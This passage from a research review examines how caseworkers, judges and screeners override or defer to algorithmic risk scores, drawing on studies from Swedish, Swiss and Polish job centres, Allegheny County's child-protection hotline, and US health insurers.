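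At Swiss job centres, the easiest response to one algorithm was to avoid it altogether. Arni and Körtner (2026), in *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment*, report on a tool in the canton of Fribourg that required caseworkers to fill in an extra questionnaire about each jobseeker. Caseworkers found it time-consuming and repetitive, and most refused to complete it until supervisors made it all but compulsory. The effort required clearly affects what staff do with an algorithm, but how it combines with workload remains uncertain.

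### The outcome nobody sees

To find out whether overrides improve decisions, a researcher has to know what would have happened without them. But outcomes are visible only for the option that someone chose, a difficulty economists call the *selective labels problem*. If a judge jails a defendant before trial, nobody learns whether the defendant would have committed a crime if released. Nor does anyone learn whether a jobseeker whom a caseworker sent on a training course would have found work without it.

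An algorithm can look better than it is if an analyst ignores how overrides affect the records. Suppose an algorithm recommends that a group of jobseekers look for work unaided, and caseworkers override it for those who seem to be struggling. The only people left to search unaided are those the caseworkers expected to cope, so the records don't show how the others would have fared without help. An analyst who judged the algorithm by these records would credit it with the caseworkers' good judgement.

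When cases are assigned to officials at random, each official gets a similar mix of people, so large differences in their results come from their decisions. Officials also vary in strictness, so researchers can observe outcomes they would not have seen if a stricter or more lenient colleague had decided the case.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang developed a method that uses these differences to study bail judges, and it works the same way for jobseekers. Suppose the algorithm recommends searching alone for everyone above a certain score. If caseworkers who let 80% of this group search alone saw 62% of those people find jobs, and caseworkers who let 90% do so saw 60% find jobs, extending the line to 100% gives 58%. This estimates how many of the whole group would have found jobs if every caseworker had followed the algorithm's recommendations. Repeating the calculation at different score cut-offs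 gives a benchmark for every caseworker, whatever share of people she lets search alone.

### Swedish jobseekers

Rambjer (2025), in *Prediction versus Discretion*, applied this method to 130,705 decisions by 892 caseworkers at the Swedish Public Employment Service in 2022. An algorithm used 26 pieces of information to predict whether a jobseeker would find work within six months. It recommended that people with good prospects search alone and that the rest join a programme, such as coaching or training. Caseworkers saw the recommendation but not the score behind it.

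Jobseekers booked a time for a remote meeting without knowing which caseworker they would meet. Rambjer checked whether this made the assignment effectively random. Traits such as age, sex and disability strongly predicted a person's score, but together they did not predict whether the person met a caseworker who often overrode the algorithm.

These caseworkers overrode 13.5% of recommendations overall, and more than half of the recommendations to join a programme. When the algorithm recommended coaching, they overrode it about two-thirds of the time, even though they had to record a reason. To move someone into coaching against the algorithm's advice, they needed a committee's approval. Rambjer's data contain no such override, but most jobseekers had not been unemployed long enough to qualify for coaching.

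Her main measure is the conditional employment rate, the share of people sent to search alone who found full-time work within six months. A higher rate means that more of the people left without help could manage without it. The caseworkers' rate was 1.3 percentage points lower than the algorithm's would have been if it had sent the same number of people to search alone. Only 20% of caseworkers did better than the algorithm, though 71% did better than a lottery.

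The employment service put the algorithm's accuracy at 68%, compared with 57% for random classification, and replaced it in 2023 because it performed poorly. The algorithm was trained on the agency's registers, and a manual check had found that 20–25% of case files mentioned a job or a course of study that the registers had missed. The agency had also raised the cut-off for people who had been unemployed longer. Rambjer estimates that this lowered the algorithm's accuracy by about one percentage point, nearly as much as the caseworkers' overrides did.

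The caseworkers may have judged well despite the lower conditional employment rate, because the algorithm predicts who will struggle to find work, not who will benefit from a programme. A caseworker might sensibly give a training place to someone with fair prospects who would benefit greatly, and refuse one to someone who would not benefit at all. This would lower her conditional employment rate but get more people into work overall.

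Rambjer therefore also compared the total number of people who found jobs, whichever option they had been given. Jobseekers who happened to meet caseworkers with higher override rates were less likely to be in full-time work six months later. Moving from no overrides to the average rate lowered employment by about 1.4 percentage points. The drop was only slightly smaller when she left out people still in a programme, who may take longer to find work because they search less while they attend.

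At 12 months, the estimated loss per override was about half as large and could easily have been due to chance. Rambjer had 12 months of follow-up data for fewer than half the cases, and some training may take more than a year to improve outcomes. The estimate of 1.3 points also relies on extending a line beyond the data. When she instead allowed every unseen outcome to be either a success or a failure, the range was so wide that either the caseworkers or the algorithm could have done better. Overall, overrides seem to have brought no visible gain and probably did some harm in the short run.

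The overrides did change who got help. The algorithm recommended programmes to 16.1% of immigrants and 6.6% of people born in Sweden. Rambjer thinks this gap was larger than their job prospects justified. After overrides, the figures were 15.3% and 12.7%. She finds that this fairer allocation lowered employment among the Swedish-born and left immigrants' employment unchanged. The result for immigrants is uncertain, because the estimate was also negative but too imprecise to rule out either no effect or a fall as large as the one among the Swedish-born.

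### Judges and merchants

Overrides have also done badly in bail decisions. Rambjer reports that Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found judges' discretion over algorithmic recommendations made these decisions less accurate on average. Bail is a clearer test than job placement because the algorithm predicts something close to what the judge is supposed to care about. Judges who depart from the recommendation can less easily say they were pursuing another goal, although a recommendation based on the risk of misconduct doesn't account for how jail affects a defendant's family or job.

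Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) ran a field experiment in the automotive industry on how letting merchants override a data-driven tool affected profits. According to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, by Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, they concluded that organisations should reconsider the value of managers' power to override such tools. But the effect of overrides may differ between kinds of product. The paper also cites research on shops where managers improved on an automated ordering system because they considered in-store handling costs, which the system ignored.

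### Child-protection calls with miscalculated scores

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania introduced a risk score for its child-protection hotline in August 2016. Call screeners decide whether to investigate a report of abuse or neglect. The software estimates the chance that each child will be removed from home and the chance of another report, and converts each to a score from 1 to 20. It shows the screener the highest score for any child in the case. If the removal score is 18 or more, the screener needs a supervisor's approval to close the case without an investigation.

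The county later discovered that some scores were wrong because database queries had returned zeros instead of the real counts. As a result, the software sometimes treated a family as if it had no relevant history. This let Fogliato and colleagues compare the scores that screeners saw with the scores they should have seen, which researchers can rarely do outside a laboratory. The study builds on a 2020 conference paper by the same three researchers.

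Screeners' decisions moved closer to the scores after the software arrived, so they were not ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, and they overrode most of the wrong scores. When a score was too low, they generally still investigated, which avoided the omission errors it could have caused.

Screeners could do this without spotting the fault because they heard the caller's account and could look up the family's records themselves. If those sources suggested danger, a screener could investigate regardless of the number. The physicians in the heart-sound trial, by contrast, had only a recording to check the AI's result against.

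Fogliato and colleagues found one exception, a slight tendency towards automation bias in cases that required a supervisor's approval to close. This fits the incentive model, in which an extra hurdle raises the confidence a person needs before overriding. This evidence is only suggestive, because these cases also had the highest scores, and a screener might hesitate to close them even without the rule. The county may also have wanted that caution, since it strongly encouraged investigation of the highest-scoring cases.

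A more basic limit of the study is that a corrected score, the one the software should have displayed, may still be wrong about the child. Screeners resisted calculation errors, many of them mild. The study doesn't show whether they could also recognise a correctly calculated score that was wrong about a particular family. Testing that would again require outcomes that nobody sees.

A randomised trial by Grimon and Mills gives firmer evidence that people and algorithms can work well together in child protection. Rambjer cites it as a case in which collaboration improved outcomes, and Arni and Körtner describe it as showing that algorithmic information helped. A trial of this kind shows the value of giving staff a score but does not by itself show the value of letting them override it, because staff might have done well by following the score in most cases and overriding it badly in a few.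 The Swedish finding about overrides and the child protection finding about scores can therefore both be true.

Racial and socioeconomic disparities in the Allegheny screeners' decisions were about the same as before the software arrived. They were substantially smaller than if the county had followed the algorithm alone, apparently because the screeners also used information other than the score. In Sweden, too, human discretion limited a gap that the algorithm would have widened.

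Discretion can also widen such gaps. Albright (2019) found that racial differences in jailing grew after courts adopted a risk tool. According to Fogliato and colleagues, judges in whiter counties followed the tool's recommendations more often. They also report that judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for black defendants than for white ones. An override that keeps a low-risk defendant in jail does the opposite of the Swedish caseworkers' corrections. Whether overrides make a system fairer depends on who makes them and in which direction, so an agency has to check both.

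### Blame in court and at the job centre

The mock-jury studies showed that people blame professionals for overriding a correct AI, but not that professionals change their decisions to avoid that blame. Albright's (2023) study of bail decisions comes closer to showing this. According to Arni and Körtner, it found that judges follow recommendations partly because doing so protects them from blame if a defendant reoffends.

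A recommendation protects a judge from blame more when she releases a defendant than when she jails one, because of the same missing outcomes that trouble researchers. If a released defendant commits a crime, the mistake is public, but nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have behaved well. A recommendation to release may therefore let a judge make a decision that she already thought right but was afraid to defend, and deference would then improve the outcome.

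In the incentive model, following the recommendation protects people from blame, which reduces the penalty for a wrong acceptance. The threshold for overriding is 35% when wrong acceptances and wrong overrides both carry a penalty of 8, and it rises to 50% if following the recommendation removes all blame. The shift would be much smaller in an office where mistakes bring little blame.

A prediction can have the opposite effect and leave the person using it less protected from blame. In the Fribourg experiment, the algorithm predicted how long each new jobseeker would be unemployed. Each of 86 caseworkers saw the prediction for a randomly chosen half of their jobseekers, 3,183 people in all. The canton hoped caseworkers would concentrate on people likely to be out of work for a long time.

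Instead, caseworkers put more effort into the easy cases. Those who saw a prediction of about three months of unemployment or less were more likely to arrange a second meeting within 30 days. These jobseekers also left unemployment sooner than similar people whose predictions stayed hidden, and their later earnings were no lower. People with long predictions got no comparable boost.

Arni and Körtner attribute this to caseworkers wanting to avoid blame. Supervisors monitored how long people stayed unemployed, and most discussed results with caseworkers even where there were no written targets. Without a prediction, a caseworker could put a slow case down to a difficult jobseeker, but that excuse no longer worked once the system had labelled the case easy. Their model implies that effort is most worthwhile when the benchmark is demanding but within reach. Consistent with this, meetings increased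 most when the caseworker also expected a short spell of unemployment.

Where predictions were hidden, caseworkers did not hold more early meetings with people they expected to find work soon. This counts against the simpler explanation that caseworkers always favour easy cases because they produce quick successes. The predictions also changed caseworkers' stated expectations very little, which suggests that they altered what caseworkers had to answer for more than what they believed. This evidence is weaker, because Arni and Körtner could measure the change in expectations for only 37% of jobseekers, usually months later.

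The blame explanation remains an interpretation, because Arni and Körtner did not test it directly by varying whether supervisors could see the predictions. Even so, the case suggests that overrides alone are not enough to judge human oversight. The algorithm made no recommendations, so there was nothing to override, and caseworkers kept their full formal authority. Its predictions still redirected their effort, although they explained less than 1% of the variation in how long people were unemployed. The caseworkers' own guesses were also poor but explained more, at 3.3%.

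### Which overrides help

The Swedish data are unusual in recording caseworkers' reasons for overriding recommendations, so overrides can be studied by reason as well as on average. Caseworkers sent some people to search for work alone even though the algorithm had recommended a programme. Rambjer compared this group's employment rate with the rate she estimated for all jobseekers if everyone had searched alone (55.6%).

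| Reason for the override | People | Employment rate compared with 55.6% |
|---|---|---|
| Already working a little, or about to start a job | 1,164 | 23.5 points higher |
| Caseworker expected them to find work | 502 | 6.8 points higher |
| Getting help from another organisation after losing their job | 295 | 16.5 points lower |
| Sits on a company's board | 448 | 17.5 points lower |
| Jobseeker declined the programme | 195 | 32.0 points lower |
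| All such overrides | 6,607 | 1.1 points lower |

On average, the overrides were statistically indistinguishable from picking people at random, but several of the individual reasons for overriding were quite informative. Caseworkers who had heard about a job offer knew something the algorithm did not, and even caseworkers' general hunches about who would find work were better than chance. The comparison is imperfect because people recommended for coaching had usually been out of work longer than the average jobseeker, but that would tend to make the caseworkers' successes more impressive.

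Caseworkers made the overrides in the bottom rows because people declined the programme or were ineligible for it, not because they expected them to find work soon, so these overrides are not failed predictions. An agency has to decide what overrides are for before it can count the good ones. Some of these were right if the agency wants to respect jobseekers' wishes, even though they lowered employment, but letting people decline was counterproductive if it wants to put the neediest people into programmes.

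The case for an override is clearest when a person has information that the algorithm lacks and that bears on the outcome, such as a job offer or the dialysis catheter that Adam Hart saw. There is also a case for overriding when the inputs are faulty, since a person with access to the original records can notice what the software has left out. A third reason is a goal that the score omits, such as lower handling costs for the shop managers or a fairer division of training places in Sweden. But people may pursue such a goal without being able to achieve it. Rambjer suspects that caseworkers were trying to pick the people who would benefit most from programmes but could not tell who they were.

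People do not always correct mistaken recommendations. Fogliato and colleagues describe a study by Bushway and colleagues (2012) of Maryland judges who received sentencing recommendations that other people had miscalculated. The judges tended to discount recommendations that were too harsh, but they gave lighter sentences for violent offences when the recommendation was mistakenly light.

Where none of these conditions holds, an override usually replaces a consistent guess with a less consistent one. This is the strongest argument for restricting discretion, and the evidence from Sweden, the bail courts and the merchants supports it. But the argument is about overrides on average. Banning all overrides would have sent people who were about to start a job to job-search courses, and would have made the Allegheny screeners follow scores calculated with records missing.

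### Could haste or thin training explain the bad overrides?

The studies that find harm measured overrides in working offices, where people had whatever time and training they had. In the drift-diffusion model, a hurried or poorly skilled reviewer overrides more often and less accurately. Rambjer's data show a similar pattern. Caseworkers who did worse than the algorithm overrode 13.9% of recommendations, compared with 12.2% among those who did better. If haste caused the difference, the harm would be a reason to give caseworkers more time rather than take away their discretion.

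Her figures offer little direct support for that reading. The better caseworkers had an average of 8.4 years' experience and the others 7.5, a difference that chance could easily produce. The two groups handled similar numbers of cases, 184 and 176. But these are crude measures of training and haste. A caseworker with years in the job may never have been taught where the algorithm fails, and the number of cases she handled in a year does not show how long each meeting lasted or how many she had in a day.

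Rambjer reports that caseworkers' hunches about who would find work came mostly from follow-up meetings, which are typically longer than first meetings and give caseworkers more information. She suggests that the extra time and information may help explain why those hunches did better than chance, as may the duty to write down a reason. Neither explanation was tested against a comparison group.

None of these field studies randomly varied caseload or training and then checked whether overrides became more accurate. The Swedish booking system already assigns jobseekers to caseworkers by chance, which would make such a test fairly easy. The agency could add 20 minutes to a random selection of meetings, show some caseworkers examples of the algorithm's past errors, and compare employment among the jobseekers whose recommendations they overrode. If the extra time and training made no difference,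 the case for limiting discretion would be much stronger.

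## Agency records and interviews: how often staff override and what stops them

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used a scoring system to sort unemployed people into three groups, each entitled to different help. Staff could change the result, but according to early ministry figures, they did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. Researchers later obtained the questionnaire, the scoring rules and internal ministry reports, and interviewed counsellors and jobseekers. They found out how many minutes each case got and what staff risked by disagreeing, which the field studies mostly could not establish. Unlike Rambjer's study in Sweden, their research did not measure whether the rare overrides improved anyone's prospects.

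### How the Polish system sorted people

A counsellor interviewed each jobseeker and entered the answers into software, which then recommended a profile. The shares in the table are official figures reported in *Poland*, a 2019 AlgorithmWatch article by the researcher Jedrzej Niklas.

| Profile | Who it was for | What they could get | Share of unemployed |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | People close to finding work | Job placement, and some other services if justified | 2–5% |
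| II | People who needed more support | The widest range, including training and subsidised work | About two-thirds |
| III | People with serious difficulties | Special programmes and outsourced services, which hardly existed | About 30% |

*Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) reconstructs the calculation from documents that the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group, won in court. The software answered eight of the questionnaire's 24 questions from existing records, including those on age, sex and length of unemployment. The counsellor answered the other 16 by ticking options on a list. Each answer or combination of answers earned between 0 and 8 points, with more points for people who seemed harder to employ. The software added up the points under two headings, how far the person was from finding work and how ready they were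 to take it, then multiplied the totals by coefficients and compared the result with fixed cut-offs.

The Ministry of Labour and Social Policy adjusted the formula to put 20% of the unemployed in profile I, 60% in profile II and 20% in profile III. It later aimed for 15%, 70% and 15%, a change it expected to affect more than a tenth of the unemployed. According to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, nobody had analysed whether the profiles matched people's needs or their chances of finding work. The official shares in the table do not match either target.

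It is hard to say which recommendations were wrong. The law required help "appropriate" to each person's needs, and a regulation listed 15 factors for job centres to weigh case by case. The formula gave those factors fixed weights, chosen partly to divide a budget. A counsellor could therefore have good legal grounds for changing a profile even when the software had worked as the ministry intended.

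### Fewer than one change in a hundred

Counsellors could accept a profile without explanation, but to change one they had to type a justification, and the software displayed a warning that "all the changes of profiles are registered in the system". In *Changing social citizenship through information technology* (2018), Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska identify the justification requirement as one reason counsellors changed few profiles, because writing the justification took time and the ministry might inspect it.

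In one account, counsellors changed 0.58% of profiles, a figure from a letter that the ministry sent to job-centre directors in 2015. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur say only that changes were "below 4 per cent". Both can be true, but they allow for very different numbers of corrected errors. If 10% of recommendations were wrong, a change rate of 0.58% could have corrected at most about 6% of the errors, and a rate of 4% up to 40%, so most errors would have remained in either case.

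Nearly half of counsellors (49.3%) had changed a profile at least once, so many knew how. In 2014 there were 234 unemployed people per counsellor, so changing 0.58% of profiles would mean between one and two changes per caseload. If those changes had been spread randomly, about three-quarters of counsellors would have made at least one. The lower actual figure suggests that some counsellors or offices made more than their share. The calculation is rough because caseloads varied between offices, but it fits AlgorithmWatch's finding that practice depended on local culture. In many places the computer's result effectively settled the decision, and in others it was one part of a wider assessment.

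Satisfaction with the tool is unlikely to explain the low override rate. In an official evaluation, 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022), which draws on interviews, documents and statistics, also found that staff were reluctant to override results despite being critical of the algorithm. These counsellors seem to have been held back more by obstacles than by deference to the algorithm, although someone can dislike a system in general and still not object to most of its results.

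### Fifteen seconds a question

One office that reported staff shortages saw 60 to 70 people a day, for about seven minutes each. If one counsellor had seen them all, the interviews alone would have filled a seven- or eight-hour day. In the time-budget model, that leaves no time for overrides.

Ministry records suggest that interviews elsewhere were even shorter. The average was 5.2 minutes in December 2014, or about 20 seconds for each question the counsellor had to answer. In 2015, 69% of interviews took four minutes or less, which allows at most 15 seconds a question. A two-minute justification would have lengthened a four-minute interview by half. Interviews also often took place in open-plan or shared offices, where jobseekers might not want to mention an illness or a debt that could have made the counsellor doubt the result.

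AlgorithmWatch gives lack of time as the main reason staff rarely overrode the system, and the ministry's figures support this. But the pressure was greatest at the start, when counsellors had to profile everyone already registered as well as new arrivals. If the backlog alone had kept interviews short, they should have become longer once it cleared, and the 2015 figures show no sign of that. An average for one month and a share for the following year are not directly comparable, and the job centres remained short of staff. But counsellors may also have kept their hurried habits, as the puzzle-solvers did after their timer disappeared. Or they may have seen no reason to spend longer on a questionnaire they thought useless, in which case their low opinion of the tool was partly why interviews were short.

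### Guidance that pointed at the jobseeker

Counsellors had a ministry handbook with step-by-step instructions, but its guidance on overrides was narrow. It allowed them to change a profile when they sensed a discrepancy between a jobseeker's attitude and "his answers". This prepared counsellors to catch people who gave false answers, but not to recognise cases that the formula handled badly. The EDPS's recommendation to train staff on examples of wrong results would have addressed the second problem.

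Some of the questions were also unclear. An experienced counsellor told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska that people struggled to understand the question "What are you able/ready to do in order to increase your chances for ..." She had to explain it at length and steer the conversation. The list of answers included commuting for more than an hour and a half each way, moving abroad and working without a contract, which Polish labour law does not allow. Jobseekers could not see the list, so they had to guess what sort of answer was wanted.

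The ministry had advised counsellors to hide the questionnaire because it feared that people would tailor their answers. It also refused to publish the formula until an administrative court ruled against it in 2016. This secrecy made errors harder to find. Jobseekers could have pointed out a wrongly ticked box immediately if they had seen it, but some did not even know they were being profiled. One told the researchers that the counsellor had started asking questions without ever mentioning a profile. Jobseekers also could not appeal against the profile, so a counsellor was unlikely to learn later that it had been wrong.

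### Managers, bonuses and what a change was worth

AlgorithmWatch reports that staff feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. The EDPS reports that managers sometimes prohibited changes altogether. These managers did not work for the ministry, because job centres had belonged to local government since 2000. The ministry could influence the centres only through legislation and the software it supplied, so local managers had considerable freedom to decide how seriously staff should take its advice. This may help to explain why practice differed so much.

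Job centres also had a financial reason to leave some profiles unchanged. Offices that got more people into work received extra funds, which they could pay to staff as bonuses. One senior manager described choosing the most motivated clients for training and internships as having to "pick raisins". In exceptional cases, the law let offices give profile II services to people in profile I, so a counsellor could help a promising client without changing their profile.

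For someone in profile III, changing profile could matter much more, because it was the only way into most programmes. But moving that person to profile II gave the counsellor more work. In one office, counsellors saw people in profile II as often as once a week and people in profile III as rarely as twice a year. A counsellor there called the third profile "a big plus" because she did not have to look after those clients and had more time for people she could help. She and her colleagues believed that many people in profile III had registered only for free health insurance, which may have been true of some.

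Even a successful change might have achieved little, because in 2011, before profiling began, fewer than 13 in every 100 registered unemployed people got a place on any programme. In the incentive model, a shortage of training places lowers G, the value of correcting an error. If G falls from 10 to 3 while effort and penalties keep their starting values, the confidence a reviewer needs rises from 21% to 43%, the same effect as the longer form had in the earlier example. The shortage may therefore have discouraged overrides even in offices with sympathetic managers.

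Sztandar-Sztanderska groups such influences under four headings. Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025), in *How Context Matters*, argues that research on oversight has concentrated on people's cognitive limitations and neglected the circumstances in which they work. Her framework separates factors related to policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. The Polish case has plausible examples of each:

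- *Policy*: the ministry wanted counsellors to have the final say and also wanted them to decide more uniformly.
- *Organisation*: each counsellor had hundreds of clients, and some managers opposed changes.
- *Professionalism*: counsellors differed over whether the profile was their own decision or the computer's.
- *Technology*: the software hid the formula and asked for a reason only when they disagreed with it.

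The framework is useful because different factors need different remedies. Training could help a counsellor who does not see the profile as hers to decide, but it would do little about the green warning. The framework does not show how much each factor contributed or rule out automation bias. A counsellor who had no time to question a result may also have been inclined to trust it.

### Steering the result without changing it

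Counsellors had much more influence than the log shows. They chose how to phrase each question, how to interpret the reply and which box to tick, and the software accepted whatever they entered. According to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, counsellors sometimes used these entries to influence the profile. Doing so required no justification and left no sign of disagreement.

Counsellors often had to make a choice. One question asked what made it difficult for the person to take up work, but none of its 22 possible answers covered homelessness or a criminal record. Counsellors in two offices described how they dealt with homeless jobseekers. One ticked "too much competition" if the main obstacle was having no address, and "lack of job search skills and self-presentation" if it was poor hygiene. Another asked further questions to find out whether the person also had a listed problem, such as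 ill health. A third approach was to make sure a homeless person ended up in profile III whatever the score.

Conditional answers caused similar trouble. If someone was willing to commute three hours a day or work abroad, but only for good pay, the counsellor had to decide on the spot whether this counted as a yes. Under the handbook, every answer to that question except "I'm not ready to do anything" counted as a sign of a good attitude, so the decision could affect the score. Counsellors also skipped questions when they thought they knew the answer. They might assume that someone who had refused job offers lacked motivation, although the refusals could have had other causes.

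Changing the inputs sometimes helped jobseekers. GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019) reports that staff sometimes adjusted a profile to meet the person's expectations. But a counsellor who steered a homeless man into profile III cut him off from most programmes, and he could neither see what she had ticked nor appeal. Counsellors who change the inputs can correct the formula's mistakes or add their own prejudices, and the log looks the same either way.

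Making open overrides difficult and risky may therefore lead staff to override covertly. In the incentive model, a long form and reprimands for wrong overrides raised the confidence a counsellor needs before overriding from 21% to 60%. If the counsellor can get the same outcome by ticking a different box, with little effort (k = 1) and no penalty because nobody will notice (B1 = 0), the threshold falls to 1/12, or about 8%. Rules meant to make counsellors more careful about overriding could therefore lead them to change results covertly on only a slight suspicion.

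Steering also deprives the agency of information. In 2014 the ministry compiled a report on the reasons for profile changes, which could have shown where the formula was weak but could not have captured cases in which a counsellor anticipated a bad result and entered something else. If homeless people appear in the data as facing "too much competition", nobody analysing the data will realise that the list needs another option.

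### Sweden's two kinds of override

Sweden's employment service made one kind of override far harder than the other. Its system recommended whether to offer a jobseeker a place in Prepare and Match, a programme of training and guidance launched in 2020. *Too Far Away from the Job Market*, a linguistic study of the letters sent to jobseekers, describes the system. A neural network trained on 1.1 million snapshots of past jobseekers estimated the person's chance of finding work within six months. The system combined this estimate with how long the person had currently been unemployed, then classed them as too near the job market for the programme, suitable for it, or too far away. The service offered places only to those classed as suitable.

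Managers instructed caseworkers to follow the recommendation in most cases. To reverse a refusal, a caseworker had to contact a special working group within the agency. Bennmarker and colleagues (2021), whom the study cites, found in interviews that some caseworkers were reluctant to do so because the group rarely granted exceptions. This reluctance can sustain itself, because if caseworkers stop asking, the agency sees few complaints and has little reason to think the refusals are wrong. The group may also have turned down requests because they were weak, but the interviews could not establish this.

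Overrides in the other direction were common: in Rambjer's data, caseworkers rejected about two-thirds of recommendations for coaching despite having to record a reason.

The comparison with Poland suggests that requiring a written justification does not by itself suppress overrides. Swedish caseworkers often had a reason that was easy to state, such as that the jobseeker had declined the programme or was about to start a job. A Polish counsellor who felt that a profile did not suit somebody had to explain a more general judgement in writing, which the ministry might inspect. The two systems differed in many other ways, so this explanation is tentative.

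Agencies in both countries also used the recommendation to ration help. The Swedish agency adjusted the boundaries between the three classes to control how many people enrolled. A caseworker who asked for an exception was therefore challenging the agency's spending as well as the algorithm's estimate, and requesting a place that might otherwise go to someone else. This is a legitimate reason for central control. But jobseekers learned from the letters only how near they were to the job market, and nothing about enrolment targets.

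Caseworkers also had trouble understanding the recommendations they were supposed to assess. The screen listed ten ranked factors but did not show whether each had raised or lowered the person's chances of finding work. One caseworker told Bennmarker and colleagues that "sometimes one cannot really understand what tilts the scale". In the study's example, a 50-year-old who has been unemployed for two weeks has an estimated 40% chance of finding work. The system classes this person as too near the job market and may list age as an important factor, even though age lowered the estimate and the classification resulted from the short time out of work.

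The ranking of factors was unreliable. The agency always put length of unemployment first, even for people whose classification depended mainly on other factors. It ranked the rest with LIME, a method that builds a simpler model to imitate the neural network near a particular case and then inspects that model. LIME can give different explanations for the same prediction. A caseworker who used the list to look for errors could easily have checked the wrong factors.

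The software also wrote the reasons in the letter, and the agency told caseworkers not to edit them. The caseworker still signed it, so she was answerable to the jobseeker for reasoning she had not written and might not understand, much like the operators Elish calls moral crumple zones.

### How offices make overriding harder

Some of the same arrangements recur in very different workplaces, including several described in earlier sections.

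| Decision | What departing from the system required |
|---|---|
| Poland: change any profile | A typed justification, visible to the ministry |
| Sweden: reject recommended coaching | A recorded reason |
| Sweden: give coaching after a refusal | Approval from a special working group |
| Allegheny County: close a case with a high removal score | A supervisor's approval |
| UC Davis: depart from the sepsis protocol | A physician's approval |

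Asking staff for reasons only when they disagree makes agreeing easier and leaves no record of why they agreed. The Polish ministry could study why counsellors had changed 0.58% of profiles but had no explanation for the other 99.42%. Requiring a reason for every acceptance would be impractical in a four-minute interview, but an office could ask for reasons in a small random sample of acceptances to check whether anyone had examined those cases.

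Requiring approval from a superior or a specialist group is a stronger barrier, because the reviewer can then only propose an override. This can be sensible where one kind of error does much more harm than the other. Allegheny County has good reason to want a second opinion before a screener closes a high-scoring case without investigation, and the supervisor may spot something the screener missed. The requirement works as a safeguard only if the approver has time to consider the request and sometimes agrees. If a group is known for refusing requests, reviewers will send it fewer of them, including justified ones.

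An agency has to record overrides to learn from them, but recording can intimidate staff, depending on what they expect the agency to do with the records. The warning to Polish counsellors mentioned that the system registered their changes, but not that anyone also checked the profiles they accepted. Because counsellors have to guess what the records are for, they may expect more blame for changing a profile than for accepting one, even if the ministry never punishes anyone. Spanish police, who followed VioGén's recommendations in 95% of cases, would also need to know whether a higher override rate would count for or against them.

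Informal discouragement from managers is the hardest barrier to detect. If a manager tells staff in a meeting not to override, the ban does not appear in the software or the handbook, and the job centre's formal rules still allow overrides. A manager may also discourage overrides without mentioning them, by praising staff who get through their interviews quickly. Staff can then infer that spending an extra ten minutes on one case will look bad.

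In Poland, patients can contest the result of an automated health-insurance check themselves, so receptionists do not have to overrule the computer or defend a judgement. Doctors' surgeries and hospitals have used the system, called e-WUŚ, since 2013 to check whether patients are insured. After bad data caused thousands of mistakes, the government let rejected patients sign a statement of disagreement, see the doctor anyway and supply proof of insurance within two weeks. GISWatch describes this as working well in most cases.

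This arrangement suits insurance because a payslip can prove that somebody is insured, whereas no document can prove that somebody belongs in profile II. It also depends on people having the right papers, which some migrants and homeless people lack. Staff can also refuse to apply it fairly. In 2018 the Polish press reported that medical staff had denied care to the sick daughter of a Romani migrant after an error in the system. GISWatch attributes the denial to both the error and the staff's discriminatory attitude.

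### What interviews can establish

Without interviews, hardly anyone outside the job centres would have known about the steering. The database shows that a jobseeker faced "too much competition" but cannot show that he was homeless. Interviews also revealed what staff believed would happen if they overrode a recommendation, and such beliefs affect their behaviour even if they are mistaken. Caseworkers who think that the Swedish working group always refuses will not approach it, whatever its actual record.

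Interviews are much weaker evidence of how common something is. The accounts of homeless jobseekers come from counsellors in two offices, while almost 350 towns and cities have a job centre, so the practice may have been widespread or unusual. Surveys can cover more people but also need careful reading. AlgorithmWatch reports that 44% of job centres found profiling useless, while GISWatch gives the same figure for staff. An office's official answer may not reflect what its counsellors think.

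People may also give the reasons that reflect best on them. A counsellor who says she had no time to question a profile sounds more conscientious than one who says she did not care. Statements that make the speaker look worse deserve more weight, such as the manager's account of choosing clients with bonuses in mind, or the counsellor's relief at not having to look after people in profile III. Ministry records independently confirm that interviews were short. There is no comparable record to support the claim that managers prohibited changes, and there probably never would be, since such instructions are usually spoken.

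Even truthful interviews cannot show what staff would have done under different conditions. Polish counsellors faced heavy caseloads, limited guidance and pressure not to make changes, all at once. They might sincerely blame the caseload, yet still have changed few profiles if it had been halved. The theoretical models predict this wherever a second constraint is strong enough to block overrides on its own.

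The ministry's records could have helped to separate these causes. Its software logged the length of interviews and the changes to profiles, and staffing differed between job centres. If well-staffed offices changed many more profiles than overstretched ones, lack of time was probably a large part of the problem. If the rates were similar, the justification, the warning or the managers were more likely causes. Comparing single interviews would be less informative, because difficult cases take longer anyway and typing a justification adds to the time. A higher rate of changes would not prove that the changes were good, and only a fresh review of a sample of profiles could have shown whether they were.

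## Company documents and lawsuits: health insurance reviewers

Polish job-centre staff said that some managers prohibited overrides, but nothing in writing confirmed it. Journalists did obtain internal documents from two large American health insurers, UnitedHealth and Cigna, including performance targets and a spreadsheet of how many claims each doctor had rejected. Patients then sued both companies, and UnitedHealth has described in court filings who makes which decisions.

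### From prediction to denial

The UnitedHealth case concerns Medicare Advantage, in which private plans provide the benefits of Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older and disabled people. After a stroke or a broken hip, many patients need weeks in a skilled nursing facility, a nursing home with daily nursing or therapy. Traditional Medicare typically covers up to 100 days there, as long as the patient still needs that level of care. NaviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary, manages these stays for UnitedHealth's own plans and for other insurers, including Humana.

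According to Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the health news site STAT, NaviHealth's algorithm, nH Predict, compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of 6 million earlier patients. It then estimates how long the patient will stay, how much therapy they will need and when they can leave.

Employees then take over. The table follows the account in UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), which calls the case managers "care coordinators".

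| Who | Number | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Case manager, usually a nurse or therapist | About 2,000 | Set review dates, approve more days, or refer the case to a physician |
| Medical director, a physician | About 122 | Approve more days or deny them |

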